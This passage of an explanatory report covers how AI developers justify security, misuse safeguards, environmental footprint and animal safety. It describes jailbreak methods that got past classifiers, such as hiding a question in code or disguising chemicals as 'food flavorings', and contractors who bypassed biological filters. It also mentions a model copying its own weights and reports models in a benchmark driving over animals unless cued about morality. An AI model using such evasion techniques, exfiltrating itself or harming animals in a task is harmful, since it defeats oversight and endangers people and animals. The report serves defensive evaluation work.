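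Anthropic said these protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. This is a weaker claim than RAND's level 3, at least on insiders. Stating the exclusion is still better than letting readers assume that the company has protected against every attacker.

The European code of practice asks developers to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal should cover at least outside attackers who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The means that Samwald and colleagues attribute to these outside attackers closely match RAND's level 3. The measures against insiders also apply to a model that tries to copy its own weights. Developers should keep a register of every place where the weights are stored, encrypt them, restrict and monitor access, check training data for tampering, and regularly have security teams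 attack their defences. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

Outsiders may see little of the resulting argument. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code requires developers to publish summaries of their safety and security documents only in limited circumstances. Developers have a reasonable case for withholding details that would help a thief, but the public then mostly has to trust whoever has read the full documents.

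### How quickly a security argument expires

RAND's levels describe attackers by the people, time and money they have, and AI is changing how much an attacker can do with each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

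AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest network, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, but success in all of them implies with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

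*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models began with a network connection but no passwords, and had to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research section. They received no other instructions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

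Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security staff or AI monitored the network for intruders. An important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. A router error also let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most company networks today.

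So the test doesn't show that these models could break into a well-run AI company and steal its weights. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a separate evaluator, Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither solved any in the top category. Still, the $168 cost is well within the budget of RAND's amateur. An amateur can't normally get these models with their safeguards off, but that protection may not last long. In 2025, models that anyone can download lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in hacking ability. AISI has since measured a shorter gap, though it cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps as quickly.

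A developer can allow for this progress in advance, but the forecasts have been too low. AISI tracks the longest hacking tasks, measured by the time they take a human expert, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Suppose a developer had written a security argument in November 2025 with enough margin for a year of progress at the slower rate. That margin would allow for tasks 2.8 times as long, but at the faster rate models would use it up in about seven months.

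The argument should therefore specify an expiry date and events that would end it sooner. These might include the release of a downloadable model that can beat a network like AISI's, or a red team succeeding with a newer model where it had failed before. A developer's own progress can also be a trigger. OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical threshold for hacking.

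The sprayer's maker has a harder version of this problem, because a machine sold in 2026 might still be working in 2040. In its justification, the maker has to explain who will supply security updates for that long and what happens to the remote controls if the updates stop. A cautious maker would design the machine to disable remote control when they do, so the farmer has to be in the field to start it.

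## How are safeguards against misuse justified?

Switching off remote control stops strangers from operating the sprayer from a distance, but it doesn't stop an owner in the field from ordering it to spray the people at the gate. For general-purpose models, much of the published work on misuse concerns biological and chemical weapons. The worry is that a model could help people with little training complete steps that used to require an expert. The developer has to show that its safeguards make this so slow and difficult that few attempts would succeed.

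### Refusals, filters, bans and bounties

Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. People keep finding jailbreaks that bypass it, so developers add classifiers to check the conversation. One classifier can check the request before the main model answers, and another can check the answer as the model writes it and stop it partway.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks customers' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer pays a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

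These measures depend on one another. A ban delays an attacker by only a few minutes if nobody checks who opens the next account, and a bounty helps only if someone fixes the vulnerabilities it uncovers.

A developer can also route risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a classifier that reroutes flagged requests from Claude Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic rerouted almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, and an update in August 2026 cut the number of rerouted biology requests by about 85%. Students still get an answer when the classifier wrongly flags their requests, so the developer can use a classifier that flags more requests. But routing is only as safe as the weaker model, so the developer must also justify letting that model answer them.

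### Five steps for evaluating the measures

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. System safeguards, such as classifiers, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as identity checks, keep some people out altogether. Maintenance safeguards, such as bounties and patching, keep the others working over time.
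3. Gather evidence that they work, from red teams, tests on existing sets of attacks, or automated attacks. Outsiders should collect this evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together are good enough, and write down why.

In the first step, the developer must state a requirement that a red team can show it has failed to meet, such as "Safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out cyberattacks." Quoting the company's usage policy is not enough, because a line like "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks" is a rule for customers that nobody can test.

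The fifth step is the hardest. If a red team needs 40 hours to get one dangerous answer, for example, the five steps give the developer no way to judge whether that is a lot. The AI Security Institute later worked with Clymer and other researchers on a way to judge this, and its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises the approach.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Clymer and colleagues assume that the model would be dangerous without safeguards, so the developer can't argue that it is harmless. The attackers in their example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

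Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what a malicious user would need to ask. Each member of a red team then tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give, and plots each tester's fulfilled requests against the time spent evading the safeguards. If the curve is still near zero after weeks of work, the safeguards are working. If it rises suddenly, the tester has probably found a universal jailbreak, which works for nearly any request.

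Testers couldn't do much testing if they kept losing their accounts to bans, so the developer lets them continue but tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks.

The red team has to be at least as good as the attackers it represents. Clymer and colleagues want testers who earn large sums for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the company. The testers should know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would, and they may start with whichever requests look easiest. A real attacker needs answers in a particular order, so letting testers choose the order makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is safer than making them look stronger.

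### From effort to expected deaths

The developer then puts the curves into a model of uplift, the extra expected harm that exists because the assistant is available. It uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts per year |
| D | Expected damage from each successful attempt, such as the number of deaths |
| t | Time that an attacker puts into an attempt |
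| f_T(t) | Probability density of t, which describes how many attackers persist for how long |
| p_none(t) | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds with no assistant |
| p_pre(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with a protected assistant |
| r | Number of harmful requests the attacker has got answered |
| Q | Number of such requests the attacker makes per day when no safeguards get in the way |
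| E(r) | Total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get r answers |

The yearly risk without the assistant is

R_none = aD ∫ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt,

and the risk with the protected assistant is

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt.

Both integrals run over all values of t from zero upwards, and average the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. The uplift is U = R_post − R_none. (The paper prints p_pre in the first formula. That must be a slip, because uplift would then be negative whenever the safeguards worked at all.)

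Experts estimate p_none, and use tests of the model's dangerous abilities to estimate p_pre. Nobody can observe p_post directly, so the developer derives it from the red team's results with the rule

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

A protected assistant gives the attacker the same chance of success as an unprotected one, but later. Suppose an attacker makes two requests a day and needs 60 answers, which takes 30 days without safeguards. If getting round the safeguards for those answers takes another 90 days, the attacker has the same chance of success on day 120 as they would have had on day 30 with an unprotected assistant. Someone who gives up after two months never reaches that chance of success. The safeguards can therefore do a lot of good without being unbreakable, provided that getting round them takes longer than most attackers are willing to keep trying. In practice, E(r) varies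 between attackers, so the paper treats it as a random variable.

Taken literally, the rule can imply that an attacker is less likely to succeed with a protected assistant (p_post) than with no assistant (p_none). That result assumes the attacker would spend a year trying to get past the classifiers and never turn to other sources, such as textbooks. A careful developer would not let p_post fall below p_none.

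Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success would kill 100 people on average. Averaged over all the attackers, the chance of success is 0.1% with no assistant, 1% with an unprotected one and 0.2% with a protected one. The expected deaths per year are

- no assistant: 20 × 0.001 × 100 = 2
- unprotected assistant: 20 × 0.01 × 100 = 20
- protected assistant: 20 × 0.002 × 100 = 4.

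The safeguards cut the uplift from 18 deaths a year to 2. The developer can release the assistant if 2 is below a threshold it set beforehand.

The result depends heavily on guesses. If each successful attempt killed a million people instead of 100, the same safeguards would leave an uplift of 20,000 deaths a year. The model also assumes that the assistant doesn't change how many people try. If news of a helpful chatbot doubled the attempts to 40, the protected assistant would be associated with 8 deaths a year, and the uplift would be 6 instead of 2. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can choose them all so that any error overstates the risk.

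The safeguards remove eight-ninths of the uplift regardless of how many attempts there are or how many people each would kill, as long as the number of attempts is the same with and without the assistant. Red-team evidence can support a claim about that proportion much more convincingly than a claim about the number of deaths.

### A universal jailbreak after release

Far more people attack a model after its release than before, and one of them may publish a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by having novices start their attempts at random times and making the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. Novices who are already partway through keep their progress and continue at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant.

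The risk rises gradually because even unhindered attempts at misuse take time. With the paper's example settings, the risk passes the threshold after three months. The hypothetical developer has promised to respond within one month by fixing the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access to the assistant, so it has about two months to spare.

The three-month figure depends on the chosen settings, though, and the one-month figure was chosen arbitrarily. The argument also requires the developer to notice the jailbreak, so its red team keeps searching social media and black markets after release. A jailbreak that one careful group keeps to itself might never appear there.

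### What red teams have found

The best public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turned the list into example conversations, which the researchers used to train the classifiers. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the list and retrain.

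The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. One apparent success resulted from an error in the surrounding software that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer.

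The prototype refused too readily for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so neither system was both tested that way and shown to add few refusals and modest computing.

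*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers later found two ways past classifiers of this kind. They could scatter a harmful question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that checked only the answer did not flag it.

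Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, their final version first screens all traffic with a probe, a test of the main model's internal activity that takes very little computation. The probe passes only about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The errors of the probe and the larger classifier are also more independent of each other than those of two ordinary classifiers, so the two work better as layers.

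| | Previous generation | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team attempts | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious flaws found | 13 | 1 |
| Serious flaws per million attempts | 18.7 | 5.1 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Extra computing (previous generation = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are clear, but the improvement in security is less certain. A serious flaw here is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight target questions. At the old rate, a red team making 198,000 attempts would find about 3.7 serious flaws on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

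Jailbreaks can also make a model less competent. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. This hinders novices, who can't tell which answers are wrong. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces competence less.

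No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final version in over 1,700 hours. An intermediate version had passed the same test, but expert attackers from outside the bounty programme later broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort. The commentator Zvi (2026) similarly notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

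Automation has since changed how much an attacker can achieve in an hour. In October 2026, Anthropic reported testing an automated red-teaming system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, with eight questions for each. The system matched or beat the best entry from the company's human bounty programmes in all 24 cases. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. In the uplift model, E(r) could therefore fall sharply once attackers have similar tools, even if the classifiers stay the same. A curve based on human testers would then be too optimistic. Anthropic writes that it cannot assure "a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

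### Eleven months with the classifiers off

All of these tests assume that the classifiers are running. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 disclosed that some of them had been off for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with Claude models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

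Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served good or bad purposes.

The review is fairly good evidence that there was no blatant misuse. It is weaker evidence that nobody disguised misuse as routine research, because people only looked at transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged as suspicious.

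The incident also exposes a weak point in the example safety case from Clymer and colleagues. Their argument depends on the safeguards staying in place, which they support partly by arguing that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them. The gap at Anthropic arose without an outsider removing any safeguards. The company concluded that other, similar gaps were now more likely, and raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

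The Risk Report describes a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model directly. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic closed the route on the day it confirmed the problem, but it had learned of the problem only through an outside tip.

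Anthropic rates the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, which Zvi considers reasonable for now. The company's change to its threshold for novel weapons is less reassuring. The threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but it now requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, since Anthropic also says they may give relevant attackers significant uplift.

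### A trial with 153 novices

Safeguards can only prevent harm that the unprotected model would have made more likely, so the gap between p_none and p_pre matters as much as any jailbreak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a direct attempt to measure something close to this gap. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet only or the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, and all participants had four hours of training in using them before being assigned to a group.

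Access to the models did not significantly affect whether people completed the core tasks. This is some of the best evidence available because it comes from measuring people's hands-on work rather than models' written answers. It suggests that novices' main obstacle in mid-2025 was a lack of laboratory skill, and that the models did not remove this obstacle.

The models may still have helped. If 10% of people would finish with the internet alone and a model doubled that to 20%, a trial with about 76 people in each group would miss the difference more often than not. The participants also had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend a year. The result applies to models that are now well over a year old, and by August 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. A developer could have used the trial to help justify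 a model released in 2025, but would need a new trial for a model released today.

Nobody has comparable evidence on how many people try. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several cases involved people using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*). These cases show that the risk is more than theoretical, but they don't give a value for a, because some of the people may not have meant to build a weapon and the count leaves out anyone who hid their purpose well enough.

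### Harms that need only a few requests

The effort curve works best for a project that needs dozens of answers over several months, but the sprayer's owner needs the machine to carry out only one harmful order. The people at the gate will have breathed in the pesticide before the maker bans the account or patches the language model. For a machine like this, the only useful measurement is how long it takes to get the first harmful order through, and the maker should rely on a separate nozzle controller instead of the language model's refusals.

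Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms as an open problem. Hacking can be one of them, since an attacker may need only a single software flaw. In June 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it look for software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Anthropic replied that several other models could find the same vulnerability. If so, the safeguards failed, but the failure provided little uplift. A developer needs to report both the failure and the size of the uplift, because the next flaw might be one that no other model can find.

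Hacking can also cause harm in many ways, which makes it difficult to write test requests that represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing harmful tasks that are especially easy or close to innocent work. If red-teamers can't get the model to help with those, they probably can't get help with the others.

### Skilled attackers

The example safety case covers novices, whose questions tend to reveal their intent. But a trained virologist can ask for help with steps that look exactly like vaccine research, because making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen. Anthropic acknowledges that sophisticated attackers know how to exploit this ambiguity. Even a classifier that has been extensively red-teamed cannot distinguish between two people who type the same words for different reasons.

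The developer can block the whole subject or find out who is asking. Anthropic still routes Fable 5 requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and it is working with the US government on a programme to give vetted life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. An identity check is good evidence that somebody works at a university but much weaker evidence of what they intend to do, so the developer still has a reason to monitor verified users.

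The estimates behind the argument also become less certain. For well-resourced groups trying to build a novel weapon, Zvi reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each group, or roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 for ten such groups. The upper figure is 400 times the lower one, and both rest on the judgement of people who have never been able to check such an estimate against events. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low.

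Outside reviewers agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below the threshold for novel weapons, but they warn that the same level of evaluation is likely to be too shallow for more powerful models (*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*).

### Models that anyone can download

Once a model's weights are public, users can remove its safeguards as easily as someone who had stolen the weights. One person can train away the refusals and share the result, after which E(r) is close to zero for everyone else. The developer can't ban anyone, patch a jailbreak or withdraw the model, so a one-month response time is no use.

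Filtering the training data has a longer-lasting effect but is still easy to undo. Clymer and colleagues leave downloadable models out of their safety case. The AI Security Institute mentions two other kinds of argument. The first is that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous even without safeguards. To support this, the developer should remove the model's refusals, train it further on the dangerous subject, and test the result, since attackers will build such a version. The argument also has to hold for as long as copies of the model exist, even as the tools around it improve.

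The second argument is that society can withstand the misuse, for example because defenders have used AI to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. In the uplift model, this lowers either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the damage if it does. This is reasonable if the defences are already working, but if they depend on what other people might do after the release, the developer is relying on a safeguard it doesn't control.

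Downloadable models also affect the justification for every other model. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a law firm's briefing, mentions fears that open-weight models could match Mythos's capabilities within six months. Suppose that a model anyone can download gives attackers the 1% chance of success from the invented example. Expected deaths from that model alone are then 20 a year. A closed model of equal ability would have zero uplift, even without safeguards. Its developer could truthfully report that uplift had fallen from 2 to 0, even though total expected deaths had risen from 4 to 20. A justification should therefore give the total risk alongside the uplift, as Zvi credits Anthropic's August report with doing.

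## How are safeguards for animals and the environment justified?

An AI system can damage the environment even when everyone who builds and uses it means well, whereas misuse requires somebody who intends harm. Running the system takes electricity, water and hardware. What the system does can also cause harm, as when the sprayer poisons a stream or crushes a fawn, or when a chatbot's advice leads to cruelty to animals.

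The first kind of harm is tiny for the sprayer. Suppose the farmer sends its language model 200 requests a day, each using 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), Google's figure for a typical text prompt. The total is 48 Wh, about the energy in a teaspoon of diesel, so the maker should focus on the harm from the spray. The first kind of harm is much larger for a company that answers billions of prompts.

### Measuring the footprint of an answer

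Google's figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The team recorded the power drawn by the machines behind the Gemini assistant and divided the energy by the number of prompts. Of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, the AI chips used 0.14, the ordinary processors and memory beside them used 0.06, idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other overheads used 0.02.

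The result depends on which activities are counted (the measurement boundary). When the team counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, the same prompt came to 0.10 Wh. Many published benchmarks use a boundary close to this one. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), which measures recent models on two generations of Nvidia chips, covers only the chips and estimates that they account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy. Multiplying a chip-only figure by 1.4 to 2 therefore gives an estimate for the whole data centre.

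Google's wider boundary still excludes training, the user's device and the network outside the data centre. Its water figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt includes water used for cooling but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.

The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt also depends on an accounting choice. Google subtracts the clean energy it buys, which brings its emissions down to 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the grids that supply its data centres emit 345 grams. Using the grid figure would triple the estimate to about 0.09 grams per prompt.

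A life-cycle study by the French developer Mistral AI, *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), used a much wider boundary that includes server manufacture. It counts grid emissions without subtracting clean-energy purchases. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant came to 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and 45 millilitres of water, which is 38 times Google's carbon figure and about 170 times its water figure. Using grid emissions for Google as well narrows the carbon gap to about twelve times. The rest could come from differences in the models, the local electricity, the hardware or the length of the replies, but the published figures aren't detailed enough to separate these.

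Mistral also reported a total footprint of 20,400 tonnes for training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months. That equals about 18 billion replies at 1.14 grams each, so unless the model had given many billions of replies by then, the per-reply figure leaves out most of its footprint. The software developer Simon Willison complains that Mistral's breakdown combines training and use in one number, which makes this hard to check.

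Other companies' figures look similar to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining what the figure covered, and Microsoft's *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh. But a median is a poor basis for calculating total energy use. Suppose nine requests use 0.2 Wh each and one long coding job uses 3 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.48 Wh, and the coding job uses over 60% of the energy.

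Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, found much the same pattern in a model of Australian universities. The most demanding 10% of requests used about 60% of the energy. AI agents may also call the model many times for each prompt that a person types. A university that multiplied the energy of a typical request by the number of prompts people typed would therefore underestimate its electricity use by a factor of about 3.4 today, and about 15 in a 2030 scenario with heavy use of agents. These modelled estimates have wide margins of error. For a university of 20,000 students, the 2026 estimate is 17 megawatt-hours a year, with a plausible range of 3 to 47.

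### Savings per answer and growth in use

The biggest measured energy savings come from improving the models. Between May 2024 and May 2025, Google cut the energy used by its median prompt by a factor of 33. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to keeping machines busier. The model improvements include activating only part of a large model for each prompt and training small models to imitate large ones, but the researchers don't measure each technique separately.

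Mistral found that a model's environmental impact is roughly proportional to its size, so a model a tenth as big has about a tenth of the impact for an answer of the same length. Developers can therefore save energy by routing easy requests to a small model. If 80% of requests could go to a model a tenth the size, energy use would fall by 72%, minus the energy used when people ask again after a bad answer. Developers can also save energy by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. *Position* (2026), which argues for judging AI systems by energy per token, collects measurements of 1.2 joules per token with 4-bit storage and 3.5 with 16-bit. These come from studies with different set-ups, so the comparison is only approximate.

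Better cooling can save less energy at the most efficient data centres. Overhead is about 8% of the energy Google uses per prompt, so better cooling could save no more than that. A data centre that uses 40 units of energy on overhead for every 100 it uses on computing could save much more. Evaporative cooling saves electricity but uses up water, so Google plans to cool new data centres in dry places with air.

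Moving work to places or hours with cleaner electricity cuts emissions without reducing energy use. Google reports that its choice of locations and purchases of clean energy cut emissions per kilowatt-hour by a factor of 1.4. Most of this reduction seems to come from the purchases, because local grid emissions fell by only about 6%.

Critics object that growth in use cancels out these savings. Google's electricity consumption kept rising from 2023 to 2024, and the International Energy Agency's central projection, quoted in *Position*, has the world's data centres going from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. A per-prompt figure therefore can't show that the total harm is falling. Efficiency isn't useless, though, since the same number of prompts would otherwise have used far more energy. The saving disappears only to the extent that cheaper answers cause the extra use, which none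 of these studies measures. A developer can avoid the dispute by reporting yearly totals and setting a limit on them, as it would for any other harm.

### Animals in the path of machines

Roe deer fawns press themselves against the ground when in danger, so they don't flee from an approaching machine. In *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* (2019), Cukor, Bartoška and colleagues flew drones with heat cameras over Czech fields 13 times just before mowing. They found 24 fawns, which gamekeepers carried to safety. The team found no dead fawns when it walked the fields after the harvest. An earlier Swedish study estimated that mowing killed 25–44% of fawns.

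These results are encouraging, but the trial was small. Even with no misses among 24 fawns, the true miss rate could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The trial also had no unsearched fields for comparison. The method works best in the early morning, when fawns stand out against the cold ground, and rain, fog or strong wind can prevent its use.

Scent repellents show why comparison fields matter. Wildlife managers often put them out before mowing to drive deer away, but this common practice is not evidence that they work. In *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, Cukor, Matějka Košinová and colleagues (2025) followed the manufacturer's instructions on 20 plots and left 5 untreated. The median number of adult deer per 10 hectares rose from 5.7 before treatment to 8.3 afterwards, but it was 7.9 on the untreated plots. Without those plots, the repellent might have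 seemed to attract deer, when more deer were probably moving into the meadows to give birth.

To avoid killing eagles, wind farms can use a camera system that identifies an approaching eagle and shuts down the turbine. *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines* reported that deaths fell by 63% at a Wyoming site with the system and rose by 113% at a nearby site without it. The estimated reduction relative to the nearby site was 82%, with an uncertainty range of 75% to 89%.

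Huso and Dalthorp (2023) object in *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate* that the study compared four years before the system with only one year after it, and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. They estimate a 50% reduction, with a margin of error from an 89% reduction to a 159% increase. The original team disputed this in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations* (2023). The team had already repeated its analysis with more data in *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (McClure, Rolek and colleagues, 2022), and put the probability that deaths fell relative to the other site at 97%. The system probably saved eagles there, but the number is uncertain. The number matters commercially because every shutdown loses power and adds wear (*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based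 system to curtail wind turbines*).

A detector also needs something to act on its warning. In Utah, engineers fenced a highway, left a gap for mule deer to cross, and installed infrared cameras that switch on flashing signs. Cramer and Hamlin (2026), in *Utah SR 73 Eagle Mountain Mule Deer Crosswalk*, found 83% fewer carcasses near the crossing. But when deer set off the signs, drivers slowed by an average of only 1.1 miles per hour, to 57.8, still above the speed limit. The fence probably caused most of the reduction in carcasses, but it also seems to have moved some collisions elsewhere, since crashes rose by 46% just beyond one end of it. Cramer and Hamlin recommend replacing the gap with a purpose-built crossing structure, which fits the general preference for removing a hazard by design.

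A driverless car could do better than those drivers because it can brake as soon as it detects an animal, but it has to detect the animal first. On October 27, 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived at a corner shop. Waymo told the news site Mission Local (2025) that the cat "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". That December, Mission Local described a video that shows the cat under the car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off.

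Waymo has not said publicly what the car's sensors detected. If they detected the cat before it went under the car, the failure resembles the sprayer's failure with the kneeling worker, in which the software treats something out of view as gone. The car would then need to keep track of the cat and wait until it came out. If the sensors never detected the cat, the car would need a sensor that covers the ground beneath it.

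Another Waymo later hit a dog, which reportedly had to be put down, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. Two cases are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are more dangerous to animals than human drivers. An official quoted in the AI Incident Database estimates that cars kill hundreds of animals a year in the city, but the city keeps no count. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is for crashes that injure people, and there is no comparable benchmark for cats.

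### How language models treat animals

Detecting an animal may not be enough to protect it when a language model controls the machine. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models drove simulated tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually used a little fuel. Rocks in the field damaged the tractor, and every model avoided almost all of them, so the models were able to steer round obstacles.

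In one version, the instructions included a line saying that the crew's score depended partly on its "morality". The line did not mention animals, and the other version left it out. The table shows how often the models chose to drive over an animal. It omits Claude Sonnet 5, whose rate was 17.8% with the morality line, because it had no comparable run without the line.

| Model | With the morality line | Without it |
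|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

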